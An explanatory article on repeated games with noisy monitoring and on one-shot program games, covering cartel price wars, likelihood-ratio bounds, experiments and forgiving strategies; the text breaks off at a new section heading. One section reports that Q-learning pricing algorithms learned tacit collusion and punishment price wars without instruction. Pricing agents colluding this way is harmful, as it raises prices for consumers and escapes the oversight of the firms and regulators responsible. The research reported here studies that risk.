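# Noisy code inspection and repeated games with imperfect monitoring

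## What does it mean to observe a move, or read a program, with noise?

In a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, the same players play a game over and over while seeing only unreliable signs of each other's past moves. A program game takes place once. Each player submits a computer program, the programs read one another, and each program then chooses a move for the player who submitted it. Because programs can misread one another, program games can raise a problem that economists know well from repeated games: how to respond to evidence of bad conduct when the evidence may be false.

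There is a large literature on repeated games with imperfect monitoring. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, lists collusion between firms, informal contracts and government credibility among their applications. The literature on program games is smaller. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest using them to model smart contracts, institutions whose rules are visible, and AI agents whose source code other agents can read.

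### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Both theories rely on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each start with a payoff of 1. Each can cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, or defect, which changes neither payoff. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

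A player's payoff is 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 5. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2012) uses these payoffs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a general benefit G from cooperation, and G = 5 gives the same table, so the two papers' results can be stated in the same units.

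Now let the two players meet in round 0, round 1, round 2 and so on, with no fixed end. A strategy is now a plan that gives a move for every possible record of earlier rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one; one can also read it as the probability that there will be a next round. A player who receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on has a total payoff of

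(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round, so receiving 5 in every round is worth 5.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects first gets 6 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 6(1 − δ) + δ, or 6 − 5δ. Once δ reaches 1/5, this is no better than the 5 from continued cooperation. Very little patience is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, provided that each player sees exactly what the other did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring.

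Perfect monitoring supports many equilibrium outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, and an opponent who defects can keep it from getting more. By the folk theorem for repeated games with perfect monitoring, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than 1 is an equilibrium outcome if δ is close enough to 1. A pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four cells of the table, which players can reach by taking turns or by following a public coin toss.

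### Who sees what

Monitoring is imperfect when players see a signal instead of the move itself, and it matters a good deal whether they all see the same signal. Under imperfect public monitoring, each round's moves a produce a signal y with probability ρ(y | a), and every player sees y. The players may all be misled about the moves, but they can still coordinate on the signals because they share the same record of them.

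Even so, noise of this kind can prevent cooperation that perfect monitoring would sustain. Karabegovic considers a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The public signal is good with probability 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/2 if one defects and 1/4 if both do. With perfect monitoring, the threat to defect forever would sustain cooperation for any discount factor δ of at least 1/3. Using an algorithm, Karabegovic finds that with the noisy signal, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome for every δ up to 0.8, at least among strategies that condition on the public record and do not randomise privately. Folk theorems are of little help in cases like this, because they concern the limit as δ approaches 1. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Topics in Repeated Games*, treats the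 joint effect of patience, monitoring and payoffs on the prospects for cooperation as a separate question.

Under imperfect private monitoring, each player gets a signal that the others do not see. The standard example is secret price-cutting. A firm whose sales drop cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen, and the rival does not know what the firm has seen. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the lack of common information. If one player defects because of a bad signal, the other may see a defection but has no record that would show whether it was punishment or an unprovoked defection.

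### Programs that read programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with other files. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and outputs a move. The players then receive the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

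Programs that always defect form one such equilibrium. Another arises when both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 5. If one player submits any other program, the comparison fails and the opponent's program defects, so the deviating player gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Unlike in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice here can affect the other's move, because the other program can respond to the program that player chose.

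In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the identical-program rule to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and notes that Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later arrived at it again.

Tennenholtz extends the construction to any finite game. All players submit the same text, which lists a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others use to keep that player's payoff as low as they can. If all the texts are identical, each program plays its part in the target. If one player's text differs, the other programs play their parts in punishing that player. By the resulting folk theorem, the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player.

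In the running example, suppose that one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y. The first gets 1 − x + 5y and the second gets 1 − y + 5x. Full cooperation by both is one equilibrium outcome. In another, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates 60 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 3 and 5.4. The second player's share of cooperation can fall as low as 20 per cent, where the payoffs are 1 and 5.8, before the first would do as well by defecting. Like its counterpart for repeated games, the theorem therefore allows some very unequal outcomes as well as full cooperation.

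The two folk theorems are similar but not identical. Tennenholtz's doesn't require patient players, since there is no future to discount. It also allows fewer feasible outcomes, because the programs randomise independently and an outcome that requires a shared coin toss may not be feasible. For example, two people may want to meet, one preferring the park and the other the café. If they share a coin toss, they always meet and each has an even chance of getting their preferred place, but if they toss separate coins, they go to different places half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, payoffs are sums of what each player's move contributes, so independent choices of x and y can achieve every pair of payoffs that a shared coin toss could.

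All this assumes that programs can be read exactly. Even then, the identical-program rule is too strict. Cooper and colleagues point out that someone from a different community might write a slightly different version of the same program, and the two versions would defect against each other. Even an extra space would cause this. Much of the later work looks for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

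### False alarms and detections

Two numbers describe an unreliable report in either setting. The false alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad report about a player who conformed, and the detection rate, q, is the probability of a bad report about a player who deviated. A player conforms in a repeated game by making the move that the agreed strategy prescribes in that round, and in a program game by submitting the agreed program. Perfect monitoring and exact reading both have p = 0 and q = 1. If p and q are equal, the report carries no information about whether the player conformed.

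The likelihood ratio q/p measures how strongly a bad report indicates a deviation. In Karabegovic's example, a bad signal has probability p = 1/3 after mutual cooperation and q = 1/2 after a single defection, so the ratio is only 1.5. A bad signal is therefore weak evidence of defection, which partly explains why cooperation is so hard to sustain there.

Block and Levine use the same two probabilities to model how players read each other's intentions. Each player adopts a code of conduct, a complete rule for how everyone should respond to signals, and then receives a signal of 0 or 1. The signal is 1 with probability p if the two codes are the same and with probability q ≥ p if they differ. The players' signals are independent, so when the codes are the same, one player may receive a 1, a false alarm, while the other receives a 0.

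A single q is often a simplification, because some deviations are easier to catch than others. Oesterheld and colleagues let each program see only one number, the difference between the two programs plus a random error. In their simplest example, a program is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, neither program ever defects, so p is 0. If one player lowers the threshold to 0.9, the difference grows by 0.1, and the other program defects with probability 0.1. Lowering it to 0.7 raises that probability to 0.3. The detection rate grows with the size of the deviation, so no single q describes the whole game.

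### Misreading, misfiring and failing to distinguish

The errors so far have been errors of observation, in which a player cooperates but is reported to have defected. In an error of execution, the player means to cooperate but defects by accident, so an accurate report shows a real defection. The two errors also affect payoffs differently. If both players cooperate and one report is wrong, each still gets 5. If one player defects by accident while the other cooperates, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0 instead of 5.

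Execution errors are formally closer to observation errors than they look. Suppose that each intended move misfires 5 per cent of the time and everyone sees the resulting move. That move is then a public signal of the intention behind it, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.95. Execution errors differ in that the signal also determines the payoffs, and both players know what happened even if they dispute why.

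In a program game, a slip can occur when a player writes the program or when the program acts. The crudest writing slip is to submit something that is not valid code. Tennenholtz excludes this case by assuming a very low payoff for anyone who does so. A valid program may still contain a stray space. An exact comparison then correctly reports a difference, and the other program defects against a player who meant to conform. A slip in action occurs when a fault changes a program's output from cooperation to defection. In a single game, nobody can respond by forgiving or punishing that defection, so the fault only changes the payoffs.

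An inspection can also fall short without making an error if it is coarse, meaning that it always gives the same report for several different programs. For example, running programs on ten test cases doesn't distinguish between those that behave alike on these cases but differently elsewhere. Repeating a coarse inspection gives the same report, whereas repeating a noisy one may give a different report because noisy reports are sometimes wrong at random.

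*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models coarse inspection. Each program in its game receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. The opponent's program determines this belief without noise, and inspection is limited only because different programs may produce the same belief. If each program produces a belief that assigns probability 1 to that program, inspection is exact. If all programs produce the same belief, inspection reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

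For a coarse inspection, p and q can only be 0 or 1. If the agreed program gets a clean report, any given deviation is either always detected or never detected, so a likelihood ratio adds nothing useful. The inspection's usefulness depends on which programs receive the same report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an error-free report of 0 or 1 can support every outcome that gives each player more than its hold-down level, provided that the report is 0 for the intended pair of programs and 1 whenever either player departs from it. The identical-program rule already works this way, since all it uses from the other program's text is whether the two programs are identical.

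Monitoring in repeated games can also be coarse. In Benso (2025), *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, players on a network see only their neighbours' moves. They see these moves correctly, but monitoring is still private and imperfect because they cannot directly observe a defection two steps away. Players can pass messages to their neighbours, and Benso shows that a folk theorem holds exactly when the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. This condition ensures that news of a player's conduct never has to pass through that player.

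### How the two settings line up

| | Repeated game | Single program game |
|---|---|---|
| What players observe | A move, or a signal of it | A whole rule of behaviour, or a report on it |
| When | After the move has affected payoffs | Before either program acts |
| Who observes | All players alike (public), or each separately (private) | Each program, reading the other |
| How often | Every round | Once, unless the rules allow more readings |
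| Possible response to a bad report | Different moves in later rounds | A different choice of the one move still to come |

The two differ most in the rows on timing and response. In the repeated game, a deviator collects the 6 before anyone observes the move, so deterrence has to come from later rounds. Permanent defection takes 4 from the deviator in every later round, a loss with a present value of 4δ/(1 − δ). That is 4 if δ is 0.5 and 36 if δ is 0.9, while the deviator gains only 1 by deviating. A patient player therefore has reason to fear even a small chance of being caught.

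In the single program game, the report arrives before the move, so a program that catches a deviation can keep the deviator from ever getting the 6. But the heaviest penalty it can impose is to withhold cooperation, which takes away 5, and patience doesn't make that penalty larger. There is also no later round in which to make up for a false alarm.

Repeated observation, however, makes false alarms harder to avoid. If the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, the agreed program has a 95 per cent chance of a clean report in a single reading. Over a hundred rounds with independent signals, a player who conforms throughout can expect about five bad reports and has roughly a 0.6 per cent chance of receiving none. A response rule that tolerates no bad reports might therefore be bearable for a single reading, but it is unworkable over a hundred rounds.

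Tennenholtz already drew this comparison when he remarked that programs extend the ideas behind folk theorems to one-shot games, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that program equilibria and repeated games lead to the same individually rational outcomes. According to Block and Levine, Levine and Pesendorfer introduced their games of partly visible intentions in 2007 as a simple alternative to repeated games. Block and Levine treat reading and repetition as complements and combine them. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld turns strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games by having the programs simulate each other.

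In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld also points out a limit to the analogy between repeated games and program games. A player in a repeated game can defect occasionally to see how an opponent reacts, but a program in a single game acts only once and must reason about what would have happened had it acted otherwise. He also expects that in practice players will usually not see each other's full source code.

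## How do trigger strategies sustain cooperation under noise, and what do they cost?

A trigger strategy cooperates until a bad signal appears, then defects for a time or for good. When players see each other's moves exactly, the threat to defect forever can sustain cooperation without ever being carried out. Under noise, players who treat every bad signal as a defection will sooner or later end their cooperation over a false alarm. But if they ignore bad signals, either of them can defect without being punished. They have to punish often enough to deter defection without destroying most of the value of cooperation.

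### A cartel in which nobody cheats

The classic treatment of this problem concerns cartels, whose firms restrict output to keep the price up even though each could earn more by secretly selling more than its share. George Stigler argued in 1964 that such secret price-cutting was the main obstacle to collusion in industries that new firms cannot easily enter. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled this argument as a repeated game with a noisy public signal.

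Each period, every firm chooses how much to produce. The market price depends on total output and a random demand shock that no firm observes. A firm knows its own output and sees the price, but can't tell whether a low price comes from another firm's overproduction or weak demand.

The firms agree on a restricted output and a trigger price. They keep to the restricted output while the price stays at or above the trigger. When the price falls below it, they all switch to their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods. These outputs are the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game and correspond to mutual defection. The higher output lowers the price and every firm's profits. The firms then return to the restricted output, whatever the price did during those periods.

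A firm that produces slightly more than its share in a normal period earns more at once, but the extra output also pushes the price down a little and makes a price war more likely. The agreement is an equilibrium only if, at the agreed output, the extra profit equals the added probability of a price war times the profit the firm would lose from a war.

Every firm can do this calculation for the others, so each knows that the others are conforming. As Green and Porter put it, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and the firms take part knowing that weak demand was the cause. If they did not respond to low prices with price wars, restricting output would not be worthwhile.

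In Green and Porter's model, a working cartel has recurrent price wars. Before it, economists had tended to see a sudden collapse in prices as the failure of a cartel or an attack on a new competitor, and some concluded that regulators had little to do in industries where prices kept collapsing. James Friedman's 1971 model of collusion without noise also relied on the threat of Cournot output, but in that model the threat prevents any price war from occurring, which makes collusion hard to recognise in market data.

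The model requires a signal that all the firms see, and it assumes that they can't single out a suspect for punishment. Where there is no market price to serve as the signal, someone may have to create one. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) proposes a rating system for firms that have agreed to share information about security breaches, because no firm can directly check how much another is withholding.

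### The price of false alarms

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much payoff players lose under such an arrangement. Suppose that after each round both players see the same signal, with false alarm rate p and detection rate q. After a bad signal, both players defect forever with probability φ, as determined by a public random draw, and otherwise keep cooperating. Raising φ makes the punishment harsher, as a longer price war does in the cartel.

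Let V be the value of this arrangement to each player. A player gets 5 in the current round and can then expect V again, unless cooperation breaks down. A breakdown has probability pφ and reduces the player's future payoff from V to 1. So

V = (1 − δ)5 + δ[V − pφ(V − 1)].

A player who defects gains 1 in the current round but raises the probability of a bad signal from p to q. The threat deters this if

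δ(q − p)φ(V − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

The left side is the extra expected punishment and the right side is the gain from defecting, weighted as a payoff in the current round. Because punishment also falls on players who have conformed, they do best with the smallest φ that satisfies the inequality. The two sides are then equal, so δφ(V − 1) is (1 − δ)/(q − p). Substituting this into the equation for V gives

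V = 5 − p/(q − p).

If p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the loss is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and each player gets 4.75.

The discount factor has dropped out because two effects cancel exactly. More patient players can deter defection with a much smaller φ, so cooperation lasts longer, but they also care more about what happens after it ends. At δ = 0.9, they need a φ of about 0.07, and cooperation lasts 135 rounds on average. At δ = 0.99, they need only about 0.007, and it lasts almost 1,500 rounds. Patience matters only for whether the arrangement is possible. Since φ can't exceed 1, δ must be at least 1/(1 + 4q − 5p), which is 0.4 in this example, twice the minimum under perfect monitoring.

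Players who punish more than necessary can lose far more than 0.25. The table compares several responses to a bad signal for δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. A price war of T rounds lowers the players' payoffs as much as switching to permanent defection with probability 1 − δᵀ, so the same equation covers both.

| Response to each bad signal | Value to each player |
|---|---|
| Permanent defection with probability 0.074 | 4.75 |
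| One round of mutual defection | 4.67 |
| Ten rounds of mutual defection | 3.52 |
| Permanent defection for certain | 3.11 |

All four responses deter defection. Making punishment certain and permanent doesn't change how the players behave, since they were already cooperating, but it shortens cooperation to an average of ten rounds and loses almost half of the 4 units that players gain from cooperation over mutual defection. A single round of mutual defection is already slightly more punishment than deterrence requires.

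### Why the likelihood ratio matters

Dividing the top and bottom of the loss by p gives

V = 5 − 1/(q/p − 1).

The loss therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio. A signal with p = 0.01 and q = 0.05 misses 19 defections out of 20, yet it supports the same payoff of 4.75 as the signal in the example if δ is at least 0.87. A signal with p = 0.4 and q = 0.8 detects four defections out of five but supports a payoff of only 4, because it flags conforming players so often. At a ratio of 1.25 the loss reaches 4, and players do no better than if they had defected from the start.

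In other games the loss is the gain from defecting divided by q/p − 1. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce derived a bound of this form in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1988, published in *Econometrica* in 1991), and also examined what changes when players pool the signals from several rounds. The bound applies to every equilibrium in which both players make the same move after every public record, however they time their punishments. Players are already playing the best equilibrium, so they can't reward a good signal with anything better. The incentive to cooperate has to come entirely from punishing bad signals, and players who conform are sometimes punished too.

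The bound also explains more of Karabegovic's example, where the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the gain from defecting is 1. The loss is then 1/(1.5 − 1) = 2, which cancels the whole benefit of cooperation, so a symmetric trigger strategy is not worthwhile however patient the players are. Karabegovic finds payoffs better than mutual defection at δ = 0.9, but they must come from equilibria in which the players sometimes take unequal roles, so that one gains when the other loses.

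When the signal is a number, such as a price, players can also choose which signals to punish. Very low prices are usually stronger evidence of overproduction than slightly low ones. For the same deterrent effect, punishing severely after the few most incriminating prices is therefore better than punishing mildly after many doubtful ones. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) proved in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best symmetric equilibria of the Green–Porter model need only two output levels, with a set of prices at each level that triggers a switch to the other. The advice to punish no more than necessary therefore applies to the expected amount of punishment, so a punishment can be severe if it is rare.

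Any such scheme makes payoffs fluctuate. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that in any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, the gain from a deviation is at most the square root of δ/(1 − δ) times the deviation's detectability times the variance of equilibrium payoffs. When signals are weak, players must therefore be very patient or accept large swings in their payoffs.

### Working too hard to avoid suspicion

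In the prisoner's dilemma, players can choose only how to respond to the noise. If they can also choose how much to cooperate, they may be able to make the signal clearer. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies two partners who can't see each other's effort. Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, capped at 1, and success pays each of them 1. An effort of a costs a partner ca², where c is a constant.

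When c is 2.8, partners who work together only once each put in an effort of 0.18 and get 0.27. They would do best with efforts of 0.36, which would give each of them 0.36, but 29 per cent of projects would still fail with nobody at fault. A partner who slipped back to 0.18 would gain 0.09 and raise the failure rate to 46 per cent, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. By the formula, deterring this lowers each partner's payoff by about 0.14. A trigger strategy built on the efficient efforts would therefore be worth at most 0.21 to each partner, less than the 0.27 they get without cooperating.

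In the best equilibrium, each partner puts in an effort of 0.5. The project then always succeeds if both conform, so a failure proves that somebody has shirked. The partners can safely threaten to return to an effort of 0.18 forever after the first failure, since they will never have to do it. Each gets 1 − c/4, or 0.30, which is below the efficient payoff because both work too hard.

Radner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the partners a higher average payoff than this at any discount factor below 1. But if the partners don't discount the future, they can reach the efficient payoff. Results for players who don't discount can therefore be a poor guide even to players who discount only very slightly. The inefficiency also depends on both partners' efforts being hidden. When only one player's conduct is hard to observe, the other can fund rewards for good results, as an employer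 can when its payments to an employee are visible.

Cartels face a milder version of the same choice. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that, under the most profitable trigger-price agreement, firms give up some profit in normal periods by not producing the monopoly output, so that price wars can be rarer and shorter.

### Price wars on the railways

Porter looked for such price wars in weekly records from 1880 to 1886 of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American grain-carrying railways that predated federal regulation. The data, as reproduced in Quantargo's *CartelStability*, include the price of shipping grain, the tonnage shipped, whether the cartel was operating and whether ice had closed the Great Lakes, the railways' main competition. Porter tested and rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in price and quantity, without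 any switching between collusion and competition.

Green and Porter illustrate their theory with a cartel whose price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, starting a ten-week price war. Normal periods last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one price war a year. These values are close to Porter's estimates for the railways. Even if no member cheated, the cartel would spend about a fifth of its time in price wars.

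Later work on the same cartel supports part of this account. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's predictions and identified several events that set off price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the cartel's unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets, which fits a theory in which bad luck starts price wars. But Ellison also found signs of secret price cuts and estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter them, so some of the railways were probably cheating as well.

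### Algorithms that learn to punish

Green and Porter thought that firms would need an explicit agreement to coordinate on something as complicated as a trigger price. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) showed that simple learning algorithms can coordinate without one. They simulated a market with two firms, each run by a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each output it might choose after each price. The algorithm experiments at random, updates the table with the results and gradually settles on the outputs with the highest estimated profits. Demand was high or low with equal probability, and the algorithms were given only the previous period's price. They were not instructed to collude and could not communicate.

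Averaged over 1,000 runs, the algorithms earned 76 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. They earned 84 per cent when demand was constant and they could see each other's outputs. After allowing for the effect of random demand, Calzolari and colleagues attribute about 9 percentage points of lost profit to imperfect monitoring. With much larger swings in demand, the algorithms still earned 72 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they could see each other's outputs.

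The algorithms had learned to start price wars. They raised output after a low price, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it. They remembered only one period, so they couldn't count how long a war had lasted and therefore couldn't follow Green and Porter's strategy exactly. Instead, they kept the increase in output small enough for the price to partly recover. They responded less strongly to this higher price in the next period, and the war gradually ended.

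This result comes from identical algorithms that trained together for hundreds of thousands of periods, and much of what they learned was specific to their partner. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain fell to about 40 per cent, then rose back above 60 per cent within a few thousand periods.

### People in the laboratory

An experiment can set the amount of noise, which studies of real cartels can't do. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator 15. Each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, equivalent to a δ of 0.9, and players changed partners between games. After each round, both players saw a number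 equal to 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, plus a random error. The researchers varied the size of the error between groups.

The likelihood-ratio formula fits this design closely and gives the same theoretical maximums that Aoyagi and Fréchette calculate. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, the gain from defecting is 1/3. The best symmetric equilibrium payoff is therefore 1 − 1/[3(q/p − 1)], or 0 if that is negative. The table compares these maximums with players' average payoffs once they had some experience. The likelihood ratios are for low signals (18 or less).

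| Noise in the public signal | Likelihood ratio | Theoretical maximum | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High | 1.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs fell as noise increased, as the theory predicts, but they were below the theoretical maximum when signals were good and above it when signals were poor. Some of the cooperation evidently had nothing to do with the threat of punishment. Another group saw their partner's move exactly but changed partners after every round, so they had no future cooperation with that partner to protect, and their payoffs still averaged 0.42. Aoyagi and Fréchette point out that they had chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation. They add that occasional mistakes would lower payoffs when noise is low, by setting off punishments, and raise them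 when noise is high, by adding accidental cooperation.

Players also punished differently from the best trigger strategy, which never returns to cooperation once a signal has fallen below the threshold. At most noise levels, the rule that best fitted their choices was to cooperate if the latest signal was above a threshold and defect if it was below, so one good signal was enough to restore cooperation. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a later experiment that kept the payoffs fixed and compared perfect monitoring with noisy public signals and noisy private signals. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions. They used more lenient strategies when signals were noisy, which offset part of the damage from the noise.

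## How much forgiveness does noise call for?

In Green and Porter's cartel, a price war punishes every firm, because a low price does not show which of them caused it. Two players who see each other's moves, even unreliably, can respond to each other directly. The simplest rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reproduced the second in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Despite its wins, tit-for-tat does badly against itself when moves can go wrong.

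### How one error spreads

Suppose that players A and B both use tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 1.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate | Defect (error) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| B | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

In round 2, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. In each round the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0, so each player averages 3. If A cooperates in round 1 but B misreads the move as a defection, B defects in round 2 and the same alternation starts there.

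Only another error can end the alternation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, mutual cooperation returns. If the player who was about to cooperate defects, both defect. These two errors are equally likely, and either pattern lasts until a further error restarts the alternation. In the long run, the players spend half their rounds alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting, for an average payoff of 3, the same as they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

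The error rate affects only how fast the expected payoff falls towards 3. If each player misreads the other's move with probability ε, the expected payoff in round t is 3 + 2(1 − 2ε)ᵗ. Half of the eventual drop has occurred by round 35 if ε is 1 per cent, and by round 7 if it is 5 per cent. Patient players lose more because they give more weight to later rounds. With 5 per cent misreadings, tit-for-tat gives each player a discounted average payoff of 4.05 at δ = 0.9 but only 3.18 at δ = 0.99.

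Players who judge each other's intentions can end up in a similar spiral. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models agents that form beliefs about whether a partner's defections are hostile. It finds that once accidents lead one agent to retaliate, the other correctly reads this as hostile and retaliates in turn. The same agent recovers against a tit-for-tat partner, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs to revise.

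### The most forgiveness that still deters defection

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse under arbitrarily low noise, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation. The repaired strategy, generous tit-for-tat, always cooperates after seeing cooperation and cooperates with a fixed probability g after seeing a defection. Ordinary tit-for-tat is the case where g is 0. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) classes generous tit-for-tat as a reactive strategy, which consists of a probability of cooperating after each of the other player's two possible last moves.

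A higher g ends retaliation sooner, but it also weakens the penalty for defecting. To find how high g can go, let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector, P the punishment payoff for mutual defection and S the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator. In the running example, R = 5, T = 6, P = 1 and S = 0. For now, we assume that errors are rare and the players are very patient.

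A generous tit-for-tat player responds only to the opponent's last move, so the opponent's best plan needs to depend only on that move too. Apart from steady cooperation, this leaves two patterns to check. (For opponents who remember two rounds, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) uses the same reasoning to cut the possible deviations to sixteen.)

An opponent who always defects gets T when forgiven and P otherwise. This is no better than cooperating if

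gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

An opponent who alternates gets T for defecting, then cooperates and gets R if forgiven or S if not. This is no better than two rounds of cooperation if

T + gR + (1 − g)S ≤ 2R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The highest forgiveness that still deters defection is the smaller of these two limits. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) attributes the same formula, arranged slightly differently, to Molander. In the running example both limits are 0.8, so players can forgive four defections out of five. Axelrod used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and many later studies adopted them. With these payoffs, the limits are 1/2 for steady defection and 1/3 for alternation, so the highest safe forgiveness is 1/3.

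For the running example, it is easy to allow for impatience and frequent errors. A defection saves 1 now. It raises the chance of a bad report from p to q, and a bad report costs the defector the other player's cooperation, worth 5, with probability 1 − g in the next round. Defection therefore doesn't pay if

5δ(q − p)(1 − g) ≥ 1, or g ≤ 1 − 1/[5δ(q − p)].

If players misread 5 per cent of moves, p is 0.05 and q is 0.95. The limit for very patient players then falls from 0.8 to 0.78. The table gives each player's long-run average payoff when both use the same forgiveness.

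| Probability of forgiving | 1% of moves misread | 5% of moves misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.69 | 4.05 |
| 1/3 | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 4.96 | 4.82 |
| Highest that deters defection | 4.99 | 4.94 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers more than half of the loss at either error rate. At the highest safe rate of forgiveness, each player gets 5 − p/(q − p), the same as under the best symmetric trigger strategy. For a signal with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and δ = 0.9, players should forgive 44 per cent of bad reports, and each gets 4.75. Generous tit-for-tat can work with private reports, whereas the trigger strategy needs a signal that both players see.

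At this limit, cooperating and defecting are worth the same to a player, so neither player has a reason to depart from the strategy. With less forgiveness, cooperating is strictly better in every round, even just after the other player seems to have defected, so each player would rather not punish.

Molander compared strategies in pairs. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a whole population, starting with 100 reactive strategies in equal numbers and using Axelrod's payoffs. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes their set-up. They drew the strategies' probabilities at random, and strategies that earned more increased their share. According to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, the strategy closest to unconditional defection at first seemed likely to take over. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then spread, and generous tit-for-tat finally displaced everything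 else. Strict retaliation was useful while there were many defectors, but once they had gone, forgiving players did better with one another.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

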